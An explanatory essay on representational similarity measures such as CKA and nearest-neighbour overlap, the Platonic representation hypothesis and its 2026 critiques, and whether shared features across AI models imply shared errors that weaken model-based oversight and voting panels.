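# Do similar internal representations make AI models fail together?

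## What does it mean for two models to represent alike and to fail alike?

AI models that different companies build and train separately can turn the same inputs into similar patterns of numbers, and they can also get the same inputs wrong. Researchers have measured both similarities, but mostly in separate studies. Whether one explains the other matters because a model that checks another model's work, or a panel of models that votes on an answer, catches mistakes only where the models fail on different inputs.

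### From an input to an answer

An image classifier can be a small neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as "dog" and "cat". The network receives a photograph as a list of pixel values and transforms that list in a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, which are numbers learned in training, then applies a simple fixed function to the results to produce a new list. Each position in the new list is a neuron, and the number at that position for a given photograph is the neuron's activation.

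Suppose the second-to-last layer has 512 neurons. A photograph of a dog then produces 512 activations, and this list of numbers is the photograph's representation at that layer. The final layer combines the 512 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. This layer is called the readout because it turns a representation into an answer.

A language model has the same parts on a larger scale. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, studied 24 models whose weights are public. They represented each text by the activations at its last token, at the end of a given layer. Google's Gemma-2-9B, one of the 24, has 42 layers. If the representation is taken at layer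 20, the readout is the remaining 22 layers plus the last step, which converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. The size of the readout therefore depends on which layer the representation comes from. In this example it is about half of the network and can do a lot of further processing, whereas the image classifier's readout is a single table of weights.

To study a model's representations, researchers run a fixed set of inputs through it and record the neurons' activations in a table, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A measure of representational similarity compares two models' tables for the same inputs and returns one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures.

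### Comparing two representations

Subtracting one table from the other does not work because the two models may have different numbers of neurons. Even when the numbers match, neuron 7 in one model need not correspond to neuron 7 in the other. Two networks could have identical activations except for the order or signs of the columns.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a deeper reason. Suppose a table of activations X feeds into a layer with weights W, which computes XW. If we multiply X by any invertible matrix A (a reversible change of coordinates) and multiply W by the inverse of A, the product is XA · A⁻¹W = XW, as before. The model gives the same answers even though every number in the representation may have changed, so the individual numbers are meaningful only in combination with the weights applied to them.

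Researchers can compare networks by how each one positions inputs relative to each other. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates this with words for animals. One measures how close "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish" are to each other within each of two language models, then compares the results. Both models probably place "cat" near "dog" and "jellyfish" far away, though they may differ on whether "dog" is closer to "cat" or to "wolf". The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described the method to the magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

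Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs of inputs at once. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, after subtracting from each column its own mean. The linear version, which is the usual one, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula looks as if it compared neurons with neurons. But Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator equals something else as well. For each model, build the table of dot products between every pair of inputs (a large dot product means that the two inputs point the same way), multiply the two tables entry by entry, and add everything up. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) reads the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables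 of similarities. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale, and 0 means that no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other.

Rotating a representation or rescaling it as a whole leaves CKA unchanged. Multiplying it by an arbitrary invertible matrix can change the score, so two networks that give identical answers on every input can still score below 1. Kornblith and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a measure unchanged by all such multiplications would give practically any two representations the same score once a layer had at least as many neurons as there were inputs.

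Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close company. For each input i, find the k inputs whose representations lie closest to it in one model, the set N(i), and the k closest in the other model, N′(i). With n inputs in total,

overlap = (1 / kn) · Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)|

which is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Here is the calculation for two invented models with a single neuron each, so that every representation is one number.

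| Input | Activation in model A | Activation in model B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | wolf | cat |
| wolf | 1 | 0 | dog | dog |
| cat | 3 | 3 | wolf | dog |
| jellyfish | 10 | 10 | cat | cat |

With k = 1, the models agree on the nearest neighbour of the wolf and of the jellyfish, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. With k = 2, they agree on both neighbours of the dog, the wolf and the cat. For the jellyfish, they share only the cat, since A's other neighbour is the wolf and B's is the dog. The overlap is now (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 0.875. With k = 3, it is 1 for any two models, because each input has only three possible neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score tends to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set, n, so an overlap means little without k and n. Linear CKA for the same eight numbers is 0.92, mainly because both models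 put the jellyfish far from everything else.

Wolfram and Schein took 2,048 texts from the web and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of one of them, an advertisement for a series on ice climbing, in two models' representations. Layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of the ten in common. Two random sets of ten would share even one text only about one time in twenty. Many of these neighbours ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, so a high overlap can come from a feature that has little to do with any question the model will have to answer. At layer 30 of the same Llama model, none of the ten neighbours were the same as at layer 10, and six of them matched layer 40 of Gemma. Any statement that two models "represent alike" therefore has to name the layers.

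The two measures can disagree. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, started with CKA, saw only a weak trend, and switched to nearest neighbours. They did so because CKA also depends on whether models agree about unrelated things, such as how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not be of much interest. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour overlap measures which inputs are neighbours but not how far away they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that how much convergence one finds between models depends partly on which measure one chooses.

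Two other common measures are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes distance. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, measures the correlation between the two models' tables of pairwise similarities. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, so 0 is a perfect match.

### Four kinds of likeness in the answers

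Answers are easier to compare than representations, because "dog" in one model's output means the same as "dog" in another's. But "similar behaviour" can mean several different things. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, model P gets questions 1 to 20 wrong. Three other models take the same test.

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer as P | Wrong where P is wrong | Same wrong answer as P |
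|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, wrong on questions 21–40 | 80% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| R, wrong on questions 1–20, picks other wrong options than P | 80% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| S, wrong on questions 1–20, picks the same wrong options as P | 80% | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Equal accuracy holds in all three rows and reveals almost nothing. Q has the same score as P and never fails where P fails.

Prediction agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. It counts shared successes as well as shared failures, so higher accuracy alone raises it. Q agrees with P on 60 questions, the lowest number possible for two models with 80% accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on at least 81% of questions.

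Counting the inputs on which both models err is closer to measuring whether they fail together, but we again have to subtract the overlap expected by chance. Two models with 80% accuracy whose errors are independent would both be wrong on about 4 of the 100 questions, while R and P are both wrong on 20. Error correlation is the extent to which models err on the same inputs more often than their error rates alone would produce.

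A shared error, in the strict sense, is one where both models give the same wrong answer. The difference between R and S is easy to overlook but matters in practice. When P and R fail together, their answers differ, so anyone comparing them can see that there is a problem, whereas P and S agree when they fail together and, in a vote of three, outvote a model that is right. On yes-or-no questions this distinction disappears because there is only one wrong answer. If a model's errors are concentrated on one kind of input because it misses or ignores a difference that matters there, that kind of input is a blind spot, and two models can have the same one.

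A representational measure cannot directly detect any of these four. Klabunde and colleagues observe in their survey that any measure that ignores the order of the neurons would be useless for comparing models' answers. It would treat a classifier that labels every dog "dog" and every cat "cat" as equivalent to one that swaps the two labels and is therefore always wrong.

### Where the question came from, and how strong it is

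In a 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow more capable, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality. They present this as good news about capability, since closer alignment between models' representations goes with better performance, but they do not address the models' mistakes.

In February 2025, Goel and colleagues cited the convergence that Huh and colleagues report and asked, "Does this also lead to more similar mistakes?" In their own data, which are answers to multiple-choice questions, mistakes do become more similar as models improve. In June 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger set of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They mention Wolfram and Schein's work and a method for translating one model's representations into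 another's, and write that such findings "suggest a mechanistic explanation" for the errors they counted. Both teams measured answers but not representations, so the link between the two was still a conjecture, though a natural one. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, are among those who have since measured both in the same models.

In the strongest of its three forms, the conjecture is that if two models represent a set of inputs similarly enough, they must fail on the same ones. A single clear counterexample would refute this, and Klabunde and colleagues warn in their survey that representations that seem similar can lead to different outputs. They think it is sounder to infer from outputs to representations. If two models give very different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

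A more moderate claim is that similarity predicts which pairs of models share errors. Individual counterexamples don't refute it, because it concerns the tendency across many pairs. Testing it requires measuring both representational similarity and shared errors for each pair, while holding accuracy fixed, since strong models might score high on both for unrelated reasons. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) start from a similar expectation that two models can represent alike and still predict differently, but that this should be less likely. Of the three claims, this one would be the most useful if true, because computing CKA requires no answer key, so researchers could use it to predict shared failures on inputs for which nobody knows the right answer.

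The weakest claim is that similar representations are some evidence of shared errors. The evidence may be slight, and the two may be linked only because both come from the same training data. Someone who accepts only this claim would still want to test both models on the same questions before relying on one to check the other.

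## Are the internal representations of different models converging?

The claim that models' representations are growing more alike rests on a small set of experiments. Several groups reran them in 2026 and came to different conclusions. They disagree partly about statistics and partly about what kind of similarity should count as convergence. Most of these experiments compare a language model with an image model, which is a much harder case than comparing two language models.

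### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues start from the idea that photographs and sentences are different records of the same world, so a model that learns the statistics of either learns something about that world. They therefore propose that networks converge even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, and the training data correspond to the shadows on the cave wall, which are all the prisoners can see of the things that cast them.

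For an idealised case, Huh and colleagues also work out what the models would converge on. Some models learn by telling apart pairs of items that occur together and pairs that do not. Under certain assumptions, the dot product between two items' representations in such a model ends up as

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The ratio compares this with the probability that independent items would have. If red and orange things often occur together, "red" and "orange" get a high similarity whether the model learns from pixels or from words. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains real models. A table of co-occurrences covers billions of items, while a representation has only a few thousand numbers, so the equation can hold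 only if the table has a far simpler structure than anyone has shown. It is also unclear what the result implies for language models, which learn in a different way.

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence within vision by comparing 78 image models. They grouped the models by their scores on a benchmark of visual tasks, then measured nearest-neighbour overlap between the models in each group. The models that scored highest had the most similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

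Comparing an image model with a language model is harder because they take different inputs. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and its caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then counted the picture-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models. Language models that shared more neighbours with DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures alone, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

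Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, few representations serve many tasks well, so models that learn to do many things have less room to differ. Second, if a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to compute it and learn different substitutes, whereas two large networks can both learn it. Third, many different networks fit the same data, but training tends to find the simple ones, and this tendency may strengthen as networks grow. The experiments cannot separate these causes, since the more capable models also tend to be larger and trained on more data.

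### How width and depth inflate the scores

A similarity score means little until we know what two unrelated models would score. Gröger and colleagues show that for CKA this chance level can be far above zero and that it rises with model size. Scores could therefore rise as models get larger even if their representations are not converging.

CKA can be high even when it compares two tables of random numbers. Suppose each table has a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d neurons. When d is large compared with n, almost any two rows of a table are nearly at right angles, so each input has a large dot product with itself and a comparatively small one with every other input. Both tables therefore produce similar patterns of dot products, and CKA measures that similarity.

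Gröger and colleagues derive a chance level of order d/n, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. For normally distributed random numbers, it is roughly d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, two random tables score about 0.16 if each has 200 neurons, 0.5 if each has 1,024, and 0.89 if each has 8,192. Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, which lowers the chance level, but the widest models in the image-text experiments have eight times as many neurons in a layer as there are inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on the models' width. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

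Depth inflates the scores further. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every layer with every layer and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score will be higher by chance alone. Deeper models are usually also wider, so width and depth usually inflate their scores together.

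The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure the chance level directly. They leave model A's table as it is and shuffle the rows of model B's table, so that A's dog might line up with B's jellyfish. Both tables keep their width and their internal structure, but any similarity that remains is due to chance. They do this 200 times and find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

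calibrated score = max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

so 0 means no clear similarity beyond chance and 1 still means a perfect match. If the observed score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, the shuffled score has to be a maximum as well. In that case they apply the same shuffle to all of B's layers and search for the best pair again each time.

They applied this correction and repeated the image-text experiment on 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction, which suggests that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are.

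Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. If two models had the same distances between all inputs, they would also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis predicts shared neighbourhoods too. But models can share neighbourhoods even when their distances are quite different.

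### What happens with 15 million items

A shared nearest neighbour is weaker evidence that two models represent things similarly when there are few candidates. Among 1,024 assorted pictures from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because nothing else is close. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the original 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the set in which the models could find neighbours, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web.

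They compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama-3B. With the original 1,024 items, the overlap at k = 10 was 0.135, so the two models shared only between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items, it was 0.008. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlaps at 15 million items are still far above chance, which also falls as the set grows, but the two models hardly ever pick the same neighbours.

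In a larger set, each model finds closer matches, but of different kinds. For a picture of a car, the image model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers instead let k grow with the set, so that the nearest 1% of items always counted as neighbours, the overlap remained stable. One per cent of 15 million is 150,000 items, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. The researchers conclude that image and language models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so in their view the original experiment measured this coarse agreement, as did Gröger and colleagues, who used a set of the same size.

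The link with capability depends on k in the same way. With a million items, better language models still shared more neighbours with DINOv2 when k was 1% of the set, but not when k was 10. The researchers also retested the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, many newer than those Huh and colleagues had used. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer and stronger models no longer followed the earlier trend, and their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued when the tests were closer to plain text prediction.

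Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about the picture, which could explain the fall in overlap, so the researchers had a language model write descriptions of about 500 words for the million pictures. This raised the overlap, but it still fell as the set grew. Finding the same neighbours in a huge set might also be harder for any two models, so they tested pairs of models of the same kind. Over the range in which the image-text overlap at k = 1 fell by a factor of fifty, the overlap between two image models or two language models fell by a factor of two at most.

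Still, overlap can fall without a loss of similarity. When the researchers added several computer-generated pictures for each caption, the overlap at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely changed. The new pictures for each caption had become each other's nearest neighbours, but the language model had only one caption to match them all. The researchers treat the drop as a flaw in the overlap measure.

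They also used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories, to locate the agreement more precisely. An image model and a text model scored 83–92% as high as two image models on CKA, but only 51–58% as high on RSA. CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which the inputs vary most, whereas RSA depends on the ranking of all distances. When the researchers kept only the three main directions in each model, the RSA between image and text models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. It barely fell for two models of the same kind, so the remaining directions are not just noise.

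### Can the correction hide a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replies to both critiques. On the enlarged set, it argues that the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items lie much closer to the query than the ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the collapse comes from testing finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* also treats the larger set as a finer test, but the two papers disagree on whether convergence should require passing it.

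The objection to Gröger and colleagues' correction is more damaging. The average CKA of two layers after shuffling has an exact formula,

average shuffled CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. D can vary a lot between layers of the same model. If the shuffled score is a maximum over all pairs of layers, the threshold τ ends up near the chance level of the most spread-out pair. The pair with the highest real similarity may be a different one, with a much lower chance level, yet the correction subtracts the higher level from its score.

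Suppose a small language model has a best similarity score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40. Its calibrated score is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A larger model in the same family has a best score of 0.70, but one very spread-out layer raises its threshold to 0.60. Its calibrated score is therefore lower, at 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, even though its raw score is higher.

The researchers looked for this effect in four families of language models, each paired with a range of image models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score.

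| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and the trend disappeared or reversed after calibration. In Pythia, the chance level grew more slowly than the raw score, and the trend remained. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Calibration also had little effect on a variant of CKA whose chance level is zero by construction.

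The correction can therefore remove a real trend. This does not establish that global convergence is real, and the researchers say only that the question "remains open". LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few to support any trend, because three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The trends also depend on clipping extreme activations, which Huh and colleagues do before they compare models. Without the clipping, the trends for the middle layer of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. A trend that reverses with a preprocessing choice is weak evidence for any kind of convergence, including the Aristotelian kind.

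### Agreeing on relations but not on distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted shared neighbourhoods with global similarity. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues point out that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two changes, they needed a global measure that ignores distances.

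They use the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all inputs. Of the two invented models, A places dog, wolf, cat and jellyfish at 0, 1, 3 and 10, and B places them at 2, 0, 3 and 10. The tree for A links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, and cat to jellyfish. The tree for B links dog to wolf, dog to cat, and cat to jellyfish. Two of the three links are the same, so the overlap is 2/3.

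On the same 204 image-text pairs, tree overlap generally rose with the models' capacity, even after calibration. Then You and colleagues also compared distances, giving each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference removes about three fifths of the weight, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6%. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score, but the rise with capacity also flattened, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

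It is doubtful that models converge "globally". As *From Plato to Aristotle* points out, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In that paper's image-text pairs, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but the researchers could not establish that they increase with model size.

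The original hypothesis does not specify which differences between two representations should be ignored, and this gap underlies these disputes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether models converge until someone specifies those differences. A test that ignores all linear differences can become nearly trivial to pass, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave. Models with different widths and objectives will generally fail a test that requires all distances to be identical.

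Even perfect agreement would not show what the models had converged on. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever there is a dog, and also when there is a horse in poor light. The pattern could represent dogs, or it could represent dogs and badly lit horses. A high similarity score between two models with this pattern cannot show which it represents, because the score would be the same in either case. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Two models could have such structures and also share the same confusion.

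### What the agreement might rest on

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why neighbours would match while distances do not. They assume that every object has a few attributes out of a long list, as a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit. Each model has a direction for each attribute and represents an object by adding up the directions of its attributes, with weights:

representation of X = A · (Z(X) ∘ M(X)) + error

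Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes X has, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Z(X) depends only on the object, so it is the same for all models. The directions A, the weights M(X) and the error vary between models. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the error is small, the dot product of two objects' representations depends mainly on the attributes the objects share. A lemon and a lime are then close together in any good model, but how close depends on how much weight that model gives to colour or taste.

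To test this, Bangachev and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to 30 representations from text, image and combined models. These networks rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. Two models' rewritten representations usually shared more neighbours than the originals, especially when one model processed images and the other text. The few exceptions were mostly pairs of models of the same kind, so this evidence is weaker for two language models. It also does not show that a particular feature in one model has a counterpart in another, because it concerns whole neighbourhoods.

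The same account also offers a reason why wide models would really be more alike. Bangachev and colleagues found that in wider layers, the directions for different attributes lie closer to right angles and interfere less with each other. This kind of similarity depends on comparing the two models' representations of the same input, so shuffling the rows would destroy it, and it would remain in the calibrated score. It may explain some of the rise in raw CKA, but not the part that calibration removed.

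Their experiment on word frequency bears more directly on errors. They gave common English words to language models and to text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, and compared the representations in groups of 500 words, from the most frequent to the rarest. The rarer the words, the less their neighbours overlapped between models. The overlap fell roughly in line with 1/√frequency, and the error of an average depends on the number of observations in the same way. The pattern held when they used only words that were a single token for every model, and when they used only one part of speech. Two models therefore seem to be most alike where both had plenty of data. If they make most of their mistakes on rarer material, a similarity score computed on common text will overstate how alike they are where they fail.

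### Two language models

A panel of AI models that answers questions or checks text usually consists of language models, and the evidence of similarity is much stronger for pairs of language models than for image-text pairs. The middle column of the next table, from *Back into Plato's Cave*, shows how the share of inputs with the same single nearest neighbour in both models changed as the set grew from about a thousand items into the millions. The last column, from *From Plato to Aristotle*, shows how much the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) typically fell each time the set doubled. For unrelated models, this overlap would halve.

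| Pair | Overlap at k = 1 as the set grows | Fall in overlap at k = 10 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Image model and language model | falls from 0.058 to 0.001 | 33% |
| Two image models | stays between 0.35 and 0.45 | 14% |
| Two language models | stays between 0.59 and 0.62 | 1% |

The figures in the last row come from very closely related models, which someone who wants an independent second opinion would be unlikely to pair. The middle column compares two sizes of OpenLlama, and the last column compares copies of a small Pythia model that differ only in their random training seed.

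However, *Back into Plato's Cave* also compares language models across families. Six language models processed detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs. Within a single category, where image and language models disagree, the language models' rankings of the distances between descriptions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between families. On the Wikipedia pictures with long descriptions, calibrated RSA scores were 0.92 to 0.99 between language models, compared with at most 0.64 for image-text pairs. Language models therefore largely agree on which of two distances is larger across the whole set, not just on which items are neighbours.

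That result depends on the text and on the layers. With the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, one pair of language models from different families reached only 0.75. The researchers attribute the low score to the captions, but people often type short, noisy text into language models too. The researchers also searched for the best-matching layers of each pair, and Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example showed that even two layers of the same model can have little in common.

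High similarity is also different from convergence, which is an increase in similarity as models improve. Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues, and *From Plato to Aristotle* all tested for an increase by pairing language models with image or video models, so their results do not settle whether two language models become more alike as both improve. Bangachev and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Across 435 pairs of representations, overlap was higher when both models were text models, when both had a lot of training data, and when both were recent. But their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the analysis mixed text and image models.

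Captions and descriptions are also easy inputs, with no question to answer. Usama and Chang instead used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to compare 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They attribute the similarity they found to constraints on how models process an input, not to a shared way of reasoning about it.

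## Do models share individual features, and do shared features bring shared blind spots?

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap compare whole representations, but researchers can also compare individual features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve, a snout or a date, that a model represents in its activations. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that similar features and similar circuits (groups of features connected by weights) form in different models. Their evidence for this universality hypothesis was a handful of examples, such as neurons in several image classifiers that respond to curves.

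Researchers have found only a partial overlap in models' features, and even a large overlap would be weak evidence that the models share blind spots.

### Matching neurons one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to near 0.3 for the worst. Some features appeared in both networks almost unchanged, while others had no close counterpart. The matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

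Two networks can hold the same information even when a neuron in one has no partner in the other. Li and colleagues point out that one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another might use five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. They found that small groups of neurons in two networks often cover the same range of variation but divide it up differently.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Amil Dravid and colleagues, compared eight vision models of different designs, five that analyse pictures and three that generate them. It counted two neurons as a match only if each was among the other's five closest counterparts. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, hands and skin tone. The generating models also helped to show what a matched neuron responds to. For example, one neuron that might have been taken for a hat detector actually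 responded to the colour red. Two models that used such a neuron to recognise hats could both mistake a red scarf for a hat.

For language models, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a stricter rule, under which each neuron had to be the other's single best match over about 10 million tokens. Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 36,864 neurons of the type they studied. Only 2,672 of them, or 7%, had a partner in GPT-2. Across four families of language models, the number of shared neurons followed

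number of shared neurons = c · xᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

where x is the number of neurons in a model and c is a constant. Because α is below 1, larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of them. The models ranged from 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. Over that range the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many shared neurons, while their share of the total falls by a factor of 3 to 7.

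This looks bad for universality, but Dravid and colleagues have an explanation that is compatible with it. A model has more features than neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of several features, an arrangement called superposition. Only the most useful features get a neuron largely to themselves. To formalise this, they assume that a network with N neurons behaves as if it solved the problem

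maximise Σ wᵣ · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here wᵣ is the importance of the r-th most important feature, sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it, and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit. If importance falls off as 1/rᵝ, with β above 1, the number of cleanly isolated features grows as N to the power 1/β, which is slower than N. Two models isolate roughly the same important features and mix the rest in different ways, so only the isolated features have a match in the other model.

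A suitable β can produce any exponent below 1, so the fit to the measured exponents is weak support for the model. A better test is the model's prediction that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the others do not. Dravid and colleagues found this in language and vision models, using indirect measures of selectivity. If they are right, two models might share many features that neuron-by-neuron matching cannot find.

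### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features, try to undo this mixing. The full list of features is called a dictionary. A common version of the network computes

f = TopK(ReLU(W(x − b) + c)), then x̂ = Df + b

where x is the representation and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The weights W and offsets b and c give each feature in the dictionary a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these numbers until x̂ is close to x.

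Researchers can then match the features of two dictionaries the same way they match neurons. But a dictionary depends on the autoencoder's training as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features had a close counterpart. The lack of counterparts for the other 70% cannot reflect a difference between models, because both autoencoders were trained on the same model. The share of features with a close counterpart was higher for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

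*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports more stable features in two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. About 60% of features in Gemini and 66% in Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary for the same model. When dictionaries were trained on different texts, a strict matching rule still paired 25–57% of the features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.

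| Comparison | Share with a match | Share without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of Pythia-160M and GPT-2 | 7% | 93% | Dravid and colleagues |
| Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, different seeds | 30% | 70% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Dictionaries of different sizes for one embedding model | 60–66% | 34–40% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| Dictionaries from different texts, strict matching | 25–57% | 43–75% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |

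Only the first row compares two different models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that when dictionaries for different language models are matched after training, only a minority of their features pair up. Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ in most of their features, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

Ognev and colleagues avoid the matching step by training one dictionary for four language models at once. The models, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families, have about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is the same dictionary entry for all four. On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations, compared with 83.1% for a dictionary made for that model alone. Reconstructing one model's activations from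 the features active in another explained about 75% of the variance.

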